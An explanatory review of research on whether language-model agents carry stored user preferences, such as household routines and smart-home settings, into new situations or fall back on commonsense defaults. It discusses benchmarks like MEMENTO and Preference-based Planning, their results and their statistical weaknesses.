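# Do language-model agents apply learned user preferences in new situations, or fall back on commonsense defaults?

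## What does it mean to apply a learned preference in a new situation?

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as calls to a calendar program or the movements of a robot, to complete a task. Examples include chat assistants with tools, personal agents that send messages for a user, and robots in simulated homes. Many of these systems keep records about their users. If a user has explained how they like the breakfast table laid, the agent can look that up the next morning instead of asking again. It is less clear what the agent does when the next request is similar but involves another room or meal, for example. It may find the old preference and adapt it, or it may do what would suit an average person, which is often close enough to what the user wants that nobody notices.

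### Weights, context and memory

A model learns general knowledge in training, such as that cups go with plates and that people eat breakfast at tables. This knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. The weights are normally the same for every user and do not change while the agent works. Facts about a particular user usually reach the model through its context, the text that the system supplies for the task at hand. But a preference can also be encoded in a small set of extra weights. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposal for a personalized agent system, contrasts this method, which makes the preference hard for anyone to see, with storing it as a readable line of text that the user can inspect and correct.

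Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the agent's choice in a form that makes the problem easy to state:

a = π(o, m, Q)

The action *a* depends on what the agent observes (*o*), what it retrieves from memory (*m*) and the user's task (*Q*). The policy π is the language model itself. When *m* is empty, the formula still returns an action. This is the commonsense default, which is what the model would do for an average user, based on its training alone. This default can be useful. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) regard the commonsense in language models as what lets agents handle unfamiliar tasks without hand-written rules. But it also means that an agent with nothing useful in memory will usually act anyway and seldom stop to say that it lacks the information.

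Episodic memory and user profile memory both matter here. Episodic memory is a record of past tasks. In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025), which introduces a household benchmark called MEMENTO, each record holds the user's instruction and the full sequence of the agent's thoughts, actions and observations while carrying it out. User profile memory is a separate store of facts about the user, without the record of how the tasks went. For example, a profile entry might link "my favorite cup" to a yellow cup with a wooden handle.

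Since the whole store may be too long to read, most systems retrieve a few items from it by similarity. A smaller model turns each stored text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the new request, and the system copies the closest matches into the context. MEMENTO compares the new instruction with the old instructions and by default supplies the five nearest records. The search therefore depends on how the user worded the two requests, not on what the robot did with the cup.

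### A cup, a plate and three requests

Suppose a user has the agent set a cup and a plate side by side on the kitchen table and calls this "my breakfast setup". A stored routine of this sort, which fixes several objects and places together, is a user pattern. (The personal meaning of a single object, as in "my favorite cup", goes by the name of object semantics.) The pattern comes down to three relations:

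- the cup is on the kitchen table
- the plate is on the kitchen table
- the cup is next to the plate

Later the user asks for the same setup in the living room, and on another day for the same at dinner.

| Request | What stays fixed | What changes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast in the kitchen again | All three relations | Nothing | Whether the user still likes it this way |
| Breakfast in the living room | Cup next to plate, both on one surface | The room and the surface | Which surface: the coffee table, a desk, a side table |
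| Dinner in the kitchen | Plate on the table, with something to drink from beside it | The occasion, and perhaps the objects | Whether a glass replaces the cup, and whether the user has other habits at dinner |

Repeating the kitchen breakfast is reuse, because the agent applies a stored preference in the same situation as before. The living room and the dinner require transfer, which means applying the preference in a situation that differs from the original but shares its structure. The right action in the table's last column is unclear because the record doesn't show whether the user would want a cup at dinner, and a sensible person in the robot's place might ask.

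### Transfer as a match between relations

In cognitive science, *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) gives a fairly precise account of what "shares its structure" means. It separates attributes, which belong to a single object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). An analogy carries over the relations and drops the attributes. Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. Two situations are therefore structurally similar to the extent that the same relations hold in both while different objects, places or occasions fill the roles. In the breakfast routine, the roles are something to drink from, something to eat from and a surface to eat at.

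The same scheme places reuse and transfer on one scale. When both attributes and relations match, Gentner calls the comparison literal similarity, as with tomorrow's breakfast in the kitchen. When mostly relations match, it is an analogy, and dinner is closer to this. If the user had said "wherever I eat, put my drink next to my plate", the agent would have an abstraction, a rule whose roles aren't tied to particular things. The boundaries between these categories aren't sharp, and breakfast at a new kitchen table is hardly a new situation.

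Not every relation carries over to a new situation, however. The sun is both hotter and more massive than its planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because only mass belongs to the connected system of relations that explains the orbit. Gentner called this preference for connected systems systematicity. In a routine, the user's reason usually connects the relations. If the cup stands by the plate because the user can use only one hand, it should stand there in every room, but if it stands there because the kitchen table is narrow, it need not stand there in the living room. A recorded routine may well include the arrangement but not the reason for it.

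Preferences also break the rule that attributes should be discarded. If the user wants the yellow cup with the wooden handle, an agent that discards color will bring the wrong cup. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) reviews a further constraint that helps here: the purpose of a comparison should determine what gets mapped.

With chat assistants there may be no arrangement to carry over, so the assistant has to rely on the reason behind the preference. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who prefers cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products and who may, for the same reasons, favor eco-friendly cleaning supplies. The two kinds of product share few relations worth mapping. The user's motive links the two choices, and the assistant has to infer that it extends from beauty products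 to cleaning supplies.

Suppose the agent sets the cup and plate side by side on the coffee table. The arrangement alone doesn't show whether the agent transferred a preference or guessed correctly. It transferred a preference if it chose the arrangement because of the stored routine, and it guessed if it would have done the same for any user. In terms of the formula, transfer requires that *m* make a difference to *a*.

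### Five steps, and where the default gets in

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes analogical transfer as retrieval, then mapping, then evaluation. Case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting solutions to old ones, has a similar cycle of retrieve, reuse, revise and retain (*Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, 2025). A slightly different division is useful for an agent that serves one user. The agent has to notice that a stored preference is relevant, retrieve it, separate its general part from the incidental part, adapt it to the new situation, and act on the result.

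Noticing that a learned preference applies is hard because most household requests make sense without personal knowledge. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* includes the log of an agent asked to set up a candle for a cozy evening. The agent found the candle and put it on the TV table, which it described as a suitable surface. The user's routine required the candle to go on a chair first and then on a table. In its written thoughts, the agent never mentioned that this user might have a habit. That system retrieves records automatically at the start of each task, so noticing there means treating a record already in the context as relevant.

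When the agent must find the right record among many, the wording of the request can mislead the search. People have the same trouble. In an experiment that Gentner reports, participants had to argue a case by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen. 70% retrieved and used a film that resembled the case on the surface, but only 30% did so when just the underlying structure matched. Retrieval by text similarity plausibly has the same weakness. A request about dinner will tend to bring back other dinners, and a request about the living room may bring back the time the robot tidied the sofa. Retrieval also depends heavily on how the case was stored. Petersen and colleagues make this point about human analogy, noting that someone who has filed the solar system under gravity may not think of it when the subject is atoms. Similarly, a preference stored as "breakfast on the kitchen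 table" may be retrieved in fewer situations than one stored as "how I like my place laid".

An agent can also store a preference but fail to retrieve it. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested personal agents on how users want an assistant to behave, such as how often it should contact them unprompted. In one case, a user objected to an unrequested reminder. All four memory systems stored the objection, but the three that searched by similarity did not retrieve it for the next decision, and the agent chose a high level of outreach for a user who wanted a low one.

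A model needs commonsense to separate what is general in a preference from what is incidental. One recorded breakfast does not show whether the kitchen, the cup or the side-by-side placement mattered, and the model can only fill the gap with general knowledge about meals. Transfer therefore needs both the stored preference and the commonsense default, but it goes wrong when general knowledge also overwrites the stored content. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of errors caused by remembered information, found that the retrieved memory is usually relevant but that the model must still decide its role: an actionable preference, a soft constraint, a superseded profile, a transferable habit, or something that should not count at all. A model that takes the side-by-side placement for an accident of one morning will drop it and lay the table in the ordinary way.

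An agent can fail to adapt a preference by copying its details too literally. In a standard puzzle from analogy research, *abc* becomes *abd*, and people have to say what *lmn* becomes. Most people would say *lmo*, because they take the rule to be "move the last letter one place on". But *lmd* is also valid if the rule is "replace the last letter with d". An agent that responds to the living-room request by setting the cup and plate on the kitchen table is copying the old location, just as *lmd* copies the old letter. Falling back on the default is the opposite failure, in which the agent fills the new roles with whatever normally goes there and loses the old relations.

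The evidence on whether language models are good at this sort of mapping is mixed. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found that models have more trouble applying a relation than identifying it. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) suggests that models can map well. Its first author rated 1,400 ideas that people and language models had produced by mapping one domain onto another. The models' ideas carried over mechanisms and organizing principles, while most of the human ideas borrowed surface features. But the task in that study called for a mapping. An agent asked for breakfast in the living room has no such instruction, so it could have the ability and not use it.

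An agent can make the correct decision and still fail to carry it out. Li and colleagues describe an agent that correctly selected a setting under which it should hide its reasoning, then wrote a reply with a section headed "Why that day:" that gave three reasons. Similarly, a household robot might plan to arrange things the way the user prefers, then put a plate where plates usually go.

If each of the five steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 59% of the time. Falling back on the default at any step can produce the same visible result, an ordinary table.

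### Why success alone proves little

An ordinary table is sometimes what the user wanted. Suppose that an agent makes correct use of memory in a share *u* of its tasks and otherwise follows the default, and that the default happens to satisfy the user in a share *d* of tasks. If the two are unrelated, the success rate is

u + (1 − u)d

With *d* at 0.8, an agent that never consults memory succeeds 80% of the time, and one that uses memory in half its tasks succeeds 90% of the time. These scores are close even though only one of the agents uses memory. With *d* at zero, they would score 0% and 50%. A high *d* is plausible. In the tests by Li and colleagues, agents with no memory of the user picked the right setting 49.6% of the time, a little above the 45.2% that random choice would give.

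In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, an agent asked to prepare a user's "afternoon refresh setup" reasoned from commonsense that this meant a jug and a cup, which happened to match the user's actual habit. A second success in the paper is harder to interpret. Asked to decorate the bedroom as the user liked, the agent fetched a plant container and a statue from the living room and placed them side by side on the chest of drawers. It earned full marks without mentioning a stored preference in its written thoughts. It may have guessed, but the goal required exactly those objects in that arrangement on that piece of furniture, which is hard to get right by luck. A retrieved record may have shaped the plan without appearing in the written thoughts, so they are weak evidence for or against the use of a learned preference.

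To tell whether an agent is applying a learned preference, researchers can test preferences that differ from the default. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) distinguishes objects that nearly everyone keeps in the same place from those whose location depends on the resident. Only the second kind can show whether a robot is using what it has learned about the resident. *CarryOn* (2026), a robot study, included a packing task for two users, some of whose habits differ from generic packing choices. For chat assistants, Guo and colleagues excluded overly generic preferences, such as a dislike of fast food, because a model can respect those without having read anything the user wrote. They also worded their test questions to avoid revealing the preference.

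A model can also guess a user's preferences from stereotypes. Li and colleagues based their simulated users on characters from two television comedies, and a model with knowledge of the shows could predict a character's settings with 53.2% accuracy. After the researchers changed the names, workplaces and locations, accuracy fell to 46.4%, close to chance.

By this standard, the breakfast example would make a poor test, because almost anyone would set a cup and a plate side by side on a table. A user who wanted the plate on the table and the cup on the windowsill would make a much better test, because an agent is unlikely to choose the windowsill without having learned the preference. But a test made up entirely of unusual preferences would poorly estimate how often ordinary users would find the table laid wrong, even though it measures well whether an agent uses its memory.

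## How well do household agents repeat a routine they have stored?

Repeating a stored routine should be easier than applying it in a new situation, because the agent has nothing to adapt. An agent that struggles to repeat a routine is unlikely to do well when the room or the meal changes.

The most direct test of reuse is MEMENTO, a household benchmark that measures how much worse an agent does when it has to get the user's wishes from memory instead of from the request. Taeyoon Kwon, Dongwook Choi and colleagues presented it in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

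### The same task, asked twice

In the first stage, memory acquisition, the instruction spells out the goal and attaches a personal meaning to it. For example, the user tells the robot to bring the cup and dish from the kitchen table to the living room, and adds that this is their dinner setup. In the second stage, memory utilization, the scene and the goal are identical, but the user only names the preference, perhaps by asking for the dinner setup. In slightly simplified notation, Kwon and colleagues describe the two stages as

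φ(I₁) → g

φ(I₂, h) → g

Here *I₁* and *I₂* are the two instructions, *h* is the record of the first stage, and φ is the agent's interpretation of what it has been told. The goal *g* is a list of objects and where each one belongs. Since *g* is the same in both lines, a lower score in the second stage reflects the shorter instruction and the need to use *h*.

The benchmark has 438 episodes in 12 simulated homes. The first stage has 201 episodes, and another 201 repeat the same tasks with the shorter instruction. The remaining 36 combine two stored preferences in one request. The household simulator is Habitat 3.0, and the robot is a virtual version of Boston Dynamics' Spot. The underlying tasks come from PARTNR, an older benchmark in which robots move objects around a house. The language model GPT-4o wrote the personal meanings. Of the 201 tasks, 89 involve object semantics and 112 involve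 user patterns. For the object tasks, the researchers added distractors, objects of the same type that look different. A red cup might stand near the blue one the user wants, so finding any cup is not enough.

The researchers also removed most of the other reasons a robot might fail. The language model chooses from a list of skills, such as navigate, pick and place, that always work. It gets accurate text descriptions of objects, so it does not have to recognize them. The system searches only records from the same home and gives the model five of them. If the five don't include the gold memory, the record that holds the information the task needs, the researchers swap it in. The search alone would have found it 96.5% of the time. Failures in the second stage therefore can't come from a failed physical action or a missing record, though a real robot could also fail in these ways.

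The way the researchers chose tasks also gave GPT-4o an advantage over the other models. They discarded 31 of 232 candidates because GPT-4o failed them five times in a row, which removed broken tasks but also any sound ones that were too hard for GPT-4o. The routines are artificial, since GPT-4o generated the habits to fit existing rearrangement tasks.

It is also somewhat unclear which tasks need memory. The researchers tried to exclude instructions that an agent could complete without it, but their annotators agreed only moderately on which ones those were (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, agents without memory did badly on the second-stage instructions, so the commonsense default was not enough for most of those instructions.

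### How much the agents lost

The main measure is the success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes in full.

| Model | Goal spelled out | One stored preference | Two stored preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 35.0% | 8.3% |
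| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.2% | 27.4% | 5.6% |

When the agents had to look up one stored preference instead of being told the goal, GPT-4o lost about 10 points and every other model lost more than 20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as GPT-4o when the user spelled out the goal, but it failed more than a third of the same tasks when it had to consult its records. A model's skill at moving objects around a house is evidently a poor predictor of how well it uses memory.

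The results for the smallest models are harder to interpret, because their memories contain many of their own failed attempts. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B records of successful and efficient runs instead, its success rate with one preference rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. GPT-4o scored slightly lower with the better records, at 80.6%.

Kwon and colleagues conclude from the last column that agents fail to coordinate multiple memories, but their comparison is a little unfair to the agents. Their poster gives an example in which an agent succeeds at one task 60% of the time, at another 80% of the time, and at the combined request 40% of the time. They count this as a loss of 30 points from the 70% average of the two tasks. However, an agent with no trouble combining memories would still have to get both tasks right, which it would do 48% of the time if its successes were independent. In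 that case, 22 of the 30 points come from having to complete both tasks.

The same calculation accounts for much of GPT-4o's drop. Squaring its 85.1% success rate with one preference gives an expected rate of about 72% with two. Its actual rate was 63.9%, a difference of only three tasks out of 36. Its percent complete, the average share of each task's goals that it achieved, fell only slightly, from 88.0% to 86.7%. Llama 3.1 70B does seem to have had trouble combining preferences. Its expected success rate was about 44%, but it completed only 8.3% of the requests, and its percent complete fell from 72.2% to 51.3%.

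GPT-4o reached its limit with three preferences. It succeeded on 22.0% of 41 such requests, compared with about 62% if successes had been independent, and its percent complete fell to 61.2%. The amount of work alone doesn't explain this drop.

### Why routines suffer more than favorite objects

When tasks depended on one preference, all the models did nearly as well on object semantics as they had when the goal was spelled out, but much worse on routines. The number of placements doesn't explain the difference, because it was almost the same for both groups of tasks. Kwon and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that routines are sequential, so a mistake at one step carries over into the next.

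A simpler explanation is that the requests leave out different amounts of information. One object request in the benchmark asks the robot to move three things to a stand: a book that was a graduation gift, a candle with a brown and blue gradient, and a round white clock with black numbers. Because the user names the destination and describes the candle and clock, the agent needs memory only to identify the book. But when the user asks for a candle to be set up for a cozy evening, the request leaves out both the places and their order. Two tasks with the same number of placements can therefore differ greatly in how much the agent has to recall.

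The commonsense default may matter too. An agent can't work out from general knowledge which book was a graduation gift, so a request for that book gives it a reason to check its records. A request for a cozy evening gives it no such reason, because it can guess a plausible setup. MEMENTO doesn't separate this effect from that of the amount of recall. A test could do so by describing most of a routine in the request and leaving out one placement, so that routines and objects required the same amount of recall.

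The good results on objects are also partly due to perfect perception. In the benchmark *PersONAL* (2025), a text description tells the agent which object belongs to whom, but the agent still has to find the object it is asked for, such as Lily's backpack. The systems tested performed substantially worse than people.

### What the failures looked like

To find out how agents used their memories, Kwon and colleagues sampled successes and failures from the second stage and sorted them by type. They found three main errors in the object tasks:

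- The agent relied on a generic description of the object and ignored the personal detail.
- The agent did not recognize that the request called for personal knowledge.
- The agent failed to find the relevant information, although it was in the context.

Agents that failed the routine tasks either substituted commonsense for the stored routine or recalled it inaccurately. Successful agents sometimes referred directly to the record, especially when the request contained a distinctive phrase such as "my go-to breakfast". At other times they worked out a plausible arrangement that happened to be right.

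| Request | Stored routine | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon refresh setup | A jug and a cup | Inferred a jug and a cup from commonsense | Success |
| Playtime | Toys on the bench | Put the toys on the TV room table | Failure |
| Candle for a cozy evening | Candle on a chair, then on a table | Put the candle straight on a table | Failure |

The agent reasoned in much the same way in the refresh and playtime cases, but the outcome depended on whether this user's habits were ordinary.

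The candle case is a less convincing example of poor service. The agent scored zero because it skipped the chair, but the candle still ended up on a table, and a user who walked in afterwards might not have noticed anything wrong. It is also hard to see why anyone would want the chair step.

These cases are the basis for the paper's best-known claim, that agents default to commonsense over personalized knowledge. They show that this happens but not how often, because the researchers report no count of failures by type and infer what the agent was doing from its written thoughts. Some of the drop in the main results could equally come from agents that consulted the right record and misread it.

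### More records, worse results

Kwon and colleagues tested whether giving agents more of their history helps by varying the number of retrieved records from one to 20, always including the gold memory. Success rates fell as the number grew, for every model they tested and for both kinds of preference. They call this information overload. They also report that agents relied more on commonsense as the number of records grew, particularly in routine tasks, but again they give no count.

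Supplying fewer records makes it more likely that the right one is missing. When the researchers stopped guaranteeing that the right record would be included, a search that returned three records missed it 13.9% of the time, and one that returned five missed it 3.5% of the time. GPT-4o succeeded at 79.5% of tasks with three records and 82.1% with five.

Better search did not reliably help. The researchers tried a reranker, in which a language model scores ten candidate records and keeps the best. For Qwen 2.5 72B with three records, this cut the share of missing gold memories from 13.9% to 7.6%, but the model's success rate fell from 70.1% to 67.2%. The researchers suspect that the reranker brought in records that resembled the request but were irrelevant to the task. Such records may be more distracting than obviously irrelevant ones.

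The researchers also tested whether the models were failing because they couldn't find a detail in so much text. They gave the models the same kind of records and instructions, but asked what personal knowledge each instruction required instead of assigning a task. GPT-4o identified the right preference every time with one record and 95.69% of the time with 20. Qwen 2.5 72B was also perfect with one record but fell to 83.19% with 20. GPT-4o, at least, could usually find the information it needed.

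This is good evidence that reading a preference and acting on it are separate abilities, but the two tests differ in more than the final action. The question indicated that there was personal knowledge to look for, while an agent in the simulator has to realize this for itself. The agent also has to keep track of the preference over a long task. GPT-4o averaged about 16 rounds of planning per second-stage request, and each round added more text about doors, tables and objects. GPT-4o also judged the answers, including its own, so the scores for them may be slightly too high.

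Four undergraduates had no such difficulty with 20 tasks in a text version of the simulator. They had a ten-minute tutorial and the same five retrieved records as the agents, and all of them completed every task. The tasks included some that GPT-4o had failed and some that combined two preferences. The participants took longer than the models but were better at consulting the records, noticing mistakes and correcting them. Four people are too few to establish a human success rate, but their results confirm that the records contain enough information to do these tasks.

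### What newer models do

All six models in MEMENTO's main results date from 2024, and several generations have followed. No later study has repeated the same two-stage test with current models. The nearest evidence comes from smart homes, where the agent operates devices such as lights and heating but does not have to move objects.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, includes 100 tasks that require a stored preference or a fact from a recent conversation. For example, a user might ask the agent to set another air conditioner "the same way as before". The designers intended these tasks to be unsolvable without the supplied memory. A simulator checks that the agent has set the right devices and left the others alone. The results below come from the setting in which models explore the home by calling tools.

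| Model | One explicit command | Several devices or conditions | Personal memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 84.4% | 86.0% |

The models did about as badly on complicated commands that involved no personal memory (middle column) as on the memory tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the memory tasks. As in MEMENTO, performance drops sharply when the agent has to use memory. But unlike MEMENTO, this benchmark has no version of each task with the goal spelled out, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from memory.

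In a second study, *Trust Your Memory*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MemHome from logs of real household requests to a Chinese smart-home assistant. In 220 of its test cases, the model must use stored information about the user to rewrite a request as a precise command. GPT-5 got 70.0% of these right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 77.7%. Information overload is unlikely to explain the errors, because the model received an average of 1.1 stored memories per case and never more than two.

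Earlier benchmarks test whether a model can recall a fact but not whether it then issues the right command, an omission the researchers call the "Memory-to-Control Gap." Their own results don't completely isolate failures to turn a recalled fact into the right command. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 73.6% on 53 requests in which memory should have played no part, so some of their errors probably had other causes. The homes were also large, averaging 117 devices, and the researchers deliberately added cases in which users had complained about the assistant's response. The scores therefore probably understate how well these models would do on everyday requests.

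The study also suggests that training can close some of the gap. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, giving it full reward only when its command had the right details, kept the user's intent and did not misuse memory. It scored 74.55% on the memory cases, higher than the much larger GPT-5. When they used their method in a live assistant for a month, the assistant's task completion rate rose by 1.34%, a small gain measured over millions of requests.

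Over several days, an agent must also distinguish routines from one-off events. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated households in which people talk, move things and change device settings, then tested several memory systems with Gemini 3.5 Flash writing the answers. In one case, a resident called Bob has a weekend coffee routine at 08:30. One night he sets the timer to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot corrects it to his weekday time of 07:00. When asked what Bob's mistaken setting was, an agent using the memory system Mem0 answered 08:30, having retrieved the routine but missed the mistake. The opposite error would be worse, because a robot that took 04:00 for the routine would repeat it.

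Mem0's five retrieved records included at least one relevant session for 82.3% of questions, but on average they covered only 37.8% of the events needed for the answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested planning and concluded that most of the systems were unreliable at using what they retrieved to constrain a plan. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only 21 planning tasks and the scores were close to those for answering questions. Mem0, for example, scored 0.526 for its plans and 0.554 for its answers, and two of the five systems scored slightly higher on plans than on answers.

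Other recent benchmarks address particular weaknesses in MEMENTO's design. *MEMORA* (2026) takes preferences, habits and routines from 45 hours of video of 18 people in their kitchens, so the behavior is real rather than invented by a language model. Its multiple-choice questions include an "information not available" option, which makes it easier to distinguish missing evidence from a forced guess. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) has packing and tidying tasks in which the household's memory specifies what a person takes to work or where things belong. *CarryOn* runs the two-stage comparison on a physical robot. The user either explains how to make a sandwich when requesting it, or states the preference in an earlier conversation and later asks only for a sandwich. The researchers restart the program between the conversation and the later request, so the robot can get the preference only from stored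 memory.

Real routines also lapse and return. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated homes in which a resident falls ill for ten days, recovers and later falls ill again. During the illness, some belongings move to different rooms, and a robot has to find them without being told about the illness. The study tests memory for habits rather than the ability to carry out a stated preference, but both require the robot to reuse what it learned earlier.

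One robot used the model Qwen3.8-27B and its full history of sightings. On the first day of the first illness, its accuracy at choosing the right room for these objects fell 47 points below its average for the previous four days. When the illness returned, the drop was only 25 points. A robot that kept only written notes hardly improved, with drops of 51 and 48 points. These figures come from three simulated households. A simple rule with no language model, which checked the rooms where an object had been seen before, improved about as much as the robot with the full history. Much of the benefit therefore came from keeping the old sightings and did not require the robot to understand why the objects had moved.

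The written notes recorded where the objects had gone but not why. In a separate run with ten households, the robots' notes contained 426 entries that placed an object in its sick-day room, and none mentioned illness. Wang and Srivastava then told one system the cause the night before the illness began. The system correctly predicted where the resident's things would go, but in seven of eight runs a later update deleted the cause from its notes.

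## Can a household agent carry a stored routine to a new place or meal?

MEMENTO mostly tests whether an agent can repeat a routine, but an appendix to *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* describes a small test of whether agents can use what they have learned about a user as a template for related situations. Kwon and colleagues give the examples of applying a breakfast routine to dinner and carrying a spatial preference from one room to another, but their test changes only the location.

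### The same routine on another piece of furniture

The researchers started with fairly simple tasks from the main benchmark that GPT-4o consistently solved, then changed where the objects in each routine had to go. The new requests named the new destination and used wording such as "this time" to signal that the rest of the routine still applied.

| Model | Location | Success rate | Percent complete |
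|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | New | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Original | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | New | 75.0% | 85.8% |

Kwon and colleagues report that GPT-4o occasionally fell back on commonsense when it should have retrieved and adapted the stored routine. They don't say how many of GPT-4o's failures were of this kind. They attribute Qwen's higher completion to the explicit wording of the new requests.

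Qwen achieved more of its goals without finishing more tasks, which is possible because percent complete gives credit for partly finished tasks. Suppose the user wants the cup and plate side by side on the coffee table. An agent that moves the cup there but forgets the plate has met one of the three goals, so it scores 33% complete and still fails the task. With the original locations, Qwen's percent complete was no higher than its success rate, so it met none of the goals in the tasks it failed. With the new locations, failed tasks were about 43% complete on average for Qwen and about 55% for GPT-4o.

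The request may also have made partial credit easier to earn because it named the destination, so an agent that remembered even one of the objects could put it in the right place. Many of MEMENTO's ordinary requests, such as the one for a candle on a cozy evening, require the agent to remember where things go. Naming the destination also meant the agent didn't have to choose a suitable surface in the new setting, which would otherwise be the hardest decision in moving a routine. The agent still had to recall which objects belonged to the routine and how to arrange them. A different piece of furniture could be in the same room, so some of these tasks may have been close to plain reuse.

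The results don't include a run of the new tasks without memory, so they don't show how many of these arrangements, if any, an agent could have guessed with no record of the user.

### What a drop of two tasks can show

The paper doesn't give the number of tasks. Twelve is the smallest number that fits all the success rates, and it also fits the completion figures. With 12 tasks, GPT-4o would have gone from 12 successes to 10, and Qwen would have had 9 both times. The calculations that follow assume 12 tasks and do not come from the paper.

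GPT-4o succeeded in 10 of 12 tasks, which gives a rough estimate of how often it can move a routine. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 55% to 95%. Two tasks succeeded before the change and failed after it, and none went the other way. An exact paired test, which counts only the tasks whose result changed, gives p = 0.5, because two changes would go in the same direction half the time if better and worse were equally likely. Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance.

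The success rates would also fit 24 or 36 tasks. With 24, GPT-4o would have failed four and p would be 0.125. With 36, it would have failed six and p would be about 0.03, below the usual 0.05 threshold.

However, the choice of tasks would bias even a larger sample. Because the researchers picked tasks that GPT-4o already solved, its score could fall but not rise. If its true success rate on tasks like these were 90%, it would fail at least two of the same 12 tasks about 34% of the time when it attempted them again with nothing changed. At a true rate of 95%, this would happen about 12% of the time. The bias is smaller if "consistently" means that GPT-4o solved each task in several separate runs. A fresh run of the original tasks alongside the new ones would have removed the bias.

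Qwen's comparison is less vulnerable to this bias because the researchers didn't use Qwen's results to choose the tasks. Qwen's success rate also didn't fall. The test shows that both models could usually transfer a simple routine when told where to apply it, but it was too small to show whether the change made the task harder.

### Learning a habit in one scene and using it in another

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Inferring the Unspoken*, and have since updated their results with newer models. Their benchmark, Preference-based Planning, has 290 household preferences, 50 simulated scenes and 5,000 test cases. The agent gets records of three earlier episodes, then a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple" in a new scene. The user never states a preference, so the agent has to infer it from the episodes, which may show several habits at once, and work out which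 one matters for the request.

The main experiments cover preferences about how to handle or store things, such as keeping perishables in the fridge, and about the order of tasks, such as cleaning surfaces before putting anything on them. Some models received video of the episodes, and others received an accurate written log of the actions and scene. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of a change of place by comparing two sets of cases. In one set, the episodes and the new request shared a room and its objects, and in the other they shared only the preference. The table shows how often each model identified the right preference.

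| Model | Input | Storage, same room | Storage, new scene | Order, same room | Order, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 95.0% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Text | 95.2% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video | 65.9% | 63.3% | 68.2% | 52.1% |
| EILEV | Video | 46.9% | 38.3% | 37.5% | 32.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Video | 33.3% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 24.9% |

The storage results are weaker evidence of transfer than they look. GPT-5.5 still named 82.0% of the storage preferences when the researchers withheld the episodes, because many of them match what most people do. The order results are good evidence of transfer, because GPT-5.5 named 78.0% of those preferences with the episodes but only 18.7% without them. It could not have got most of those answers from commonsense, and it had never seen the user in that scene.

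Xu and colleagues conclude that models working from text transfer preferences better, because a preference described in words omits the details of the room. The results only partly support this. Among the video models, Gemini lost 16 points on order preferences in a new scene and GPT-5.5 lost nine, but the other two lost only five and eight. Those two scored poorly in both settings, so their scores had less room to fall. The text models' task was also easier, since they received the actions as words and didn't have to recognize them on screen.

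Naming a preference is also different from following it. In a second test, the models wrote a plan, and the researchers counted how many actions they would have to add, remove or replace to turn it into the correct one. The results for GPT-5.5 were:

| How the model planned | Storage (about 16 actions) | Order (about 36 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the episodes | 6.07 edits | 21.92 edits |
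| After stating the preference it inferred | 2.41 edits | 12.48 edits |
| After receiving the correct preference | 0.14 edits | 9.77 edits |

GPT-5.5 had the same episodes in the first two rows, but it made over 40% fewer errors when it stated the preference first. The prompt in the first row didn't mention preferences. GPT-5.5 could evidently infer many of these habits but often didn't use them unless prompted to look for them. Gemini made a similar mistake when the episodes showed a user who washes fruit before cutting it. When Gemini planned directly, it often skipped the washing. It was much more likely to include that step when it first wrote down that the user goes to the sink before using the knife.

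The researchers also checked whether plans satisfied the literal instruction, regardless of the hidden preference. Every language model they evaluated produced plans that did so more than 95% of the time. A test that checked only whether the agent had prepared the apple would have missed nearly all of the preference errors.

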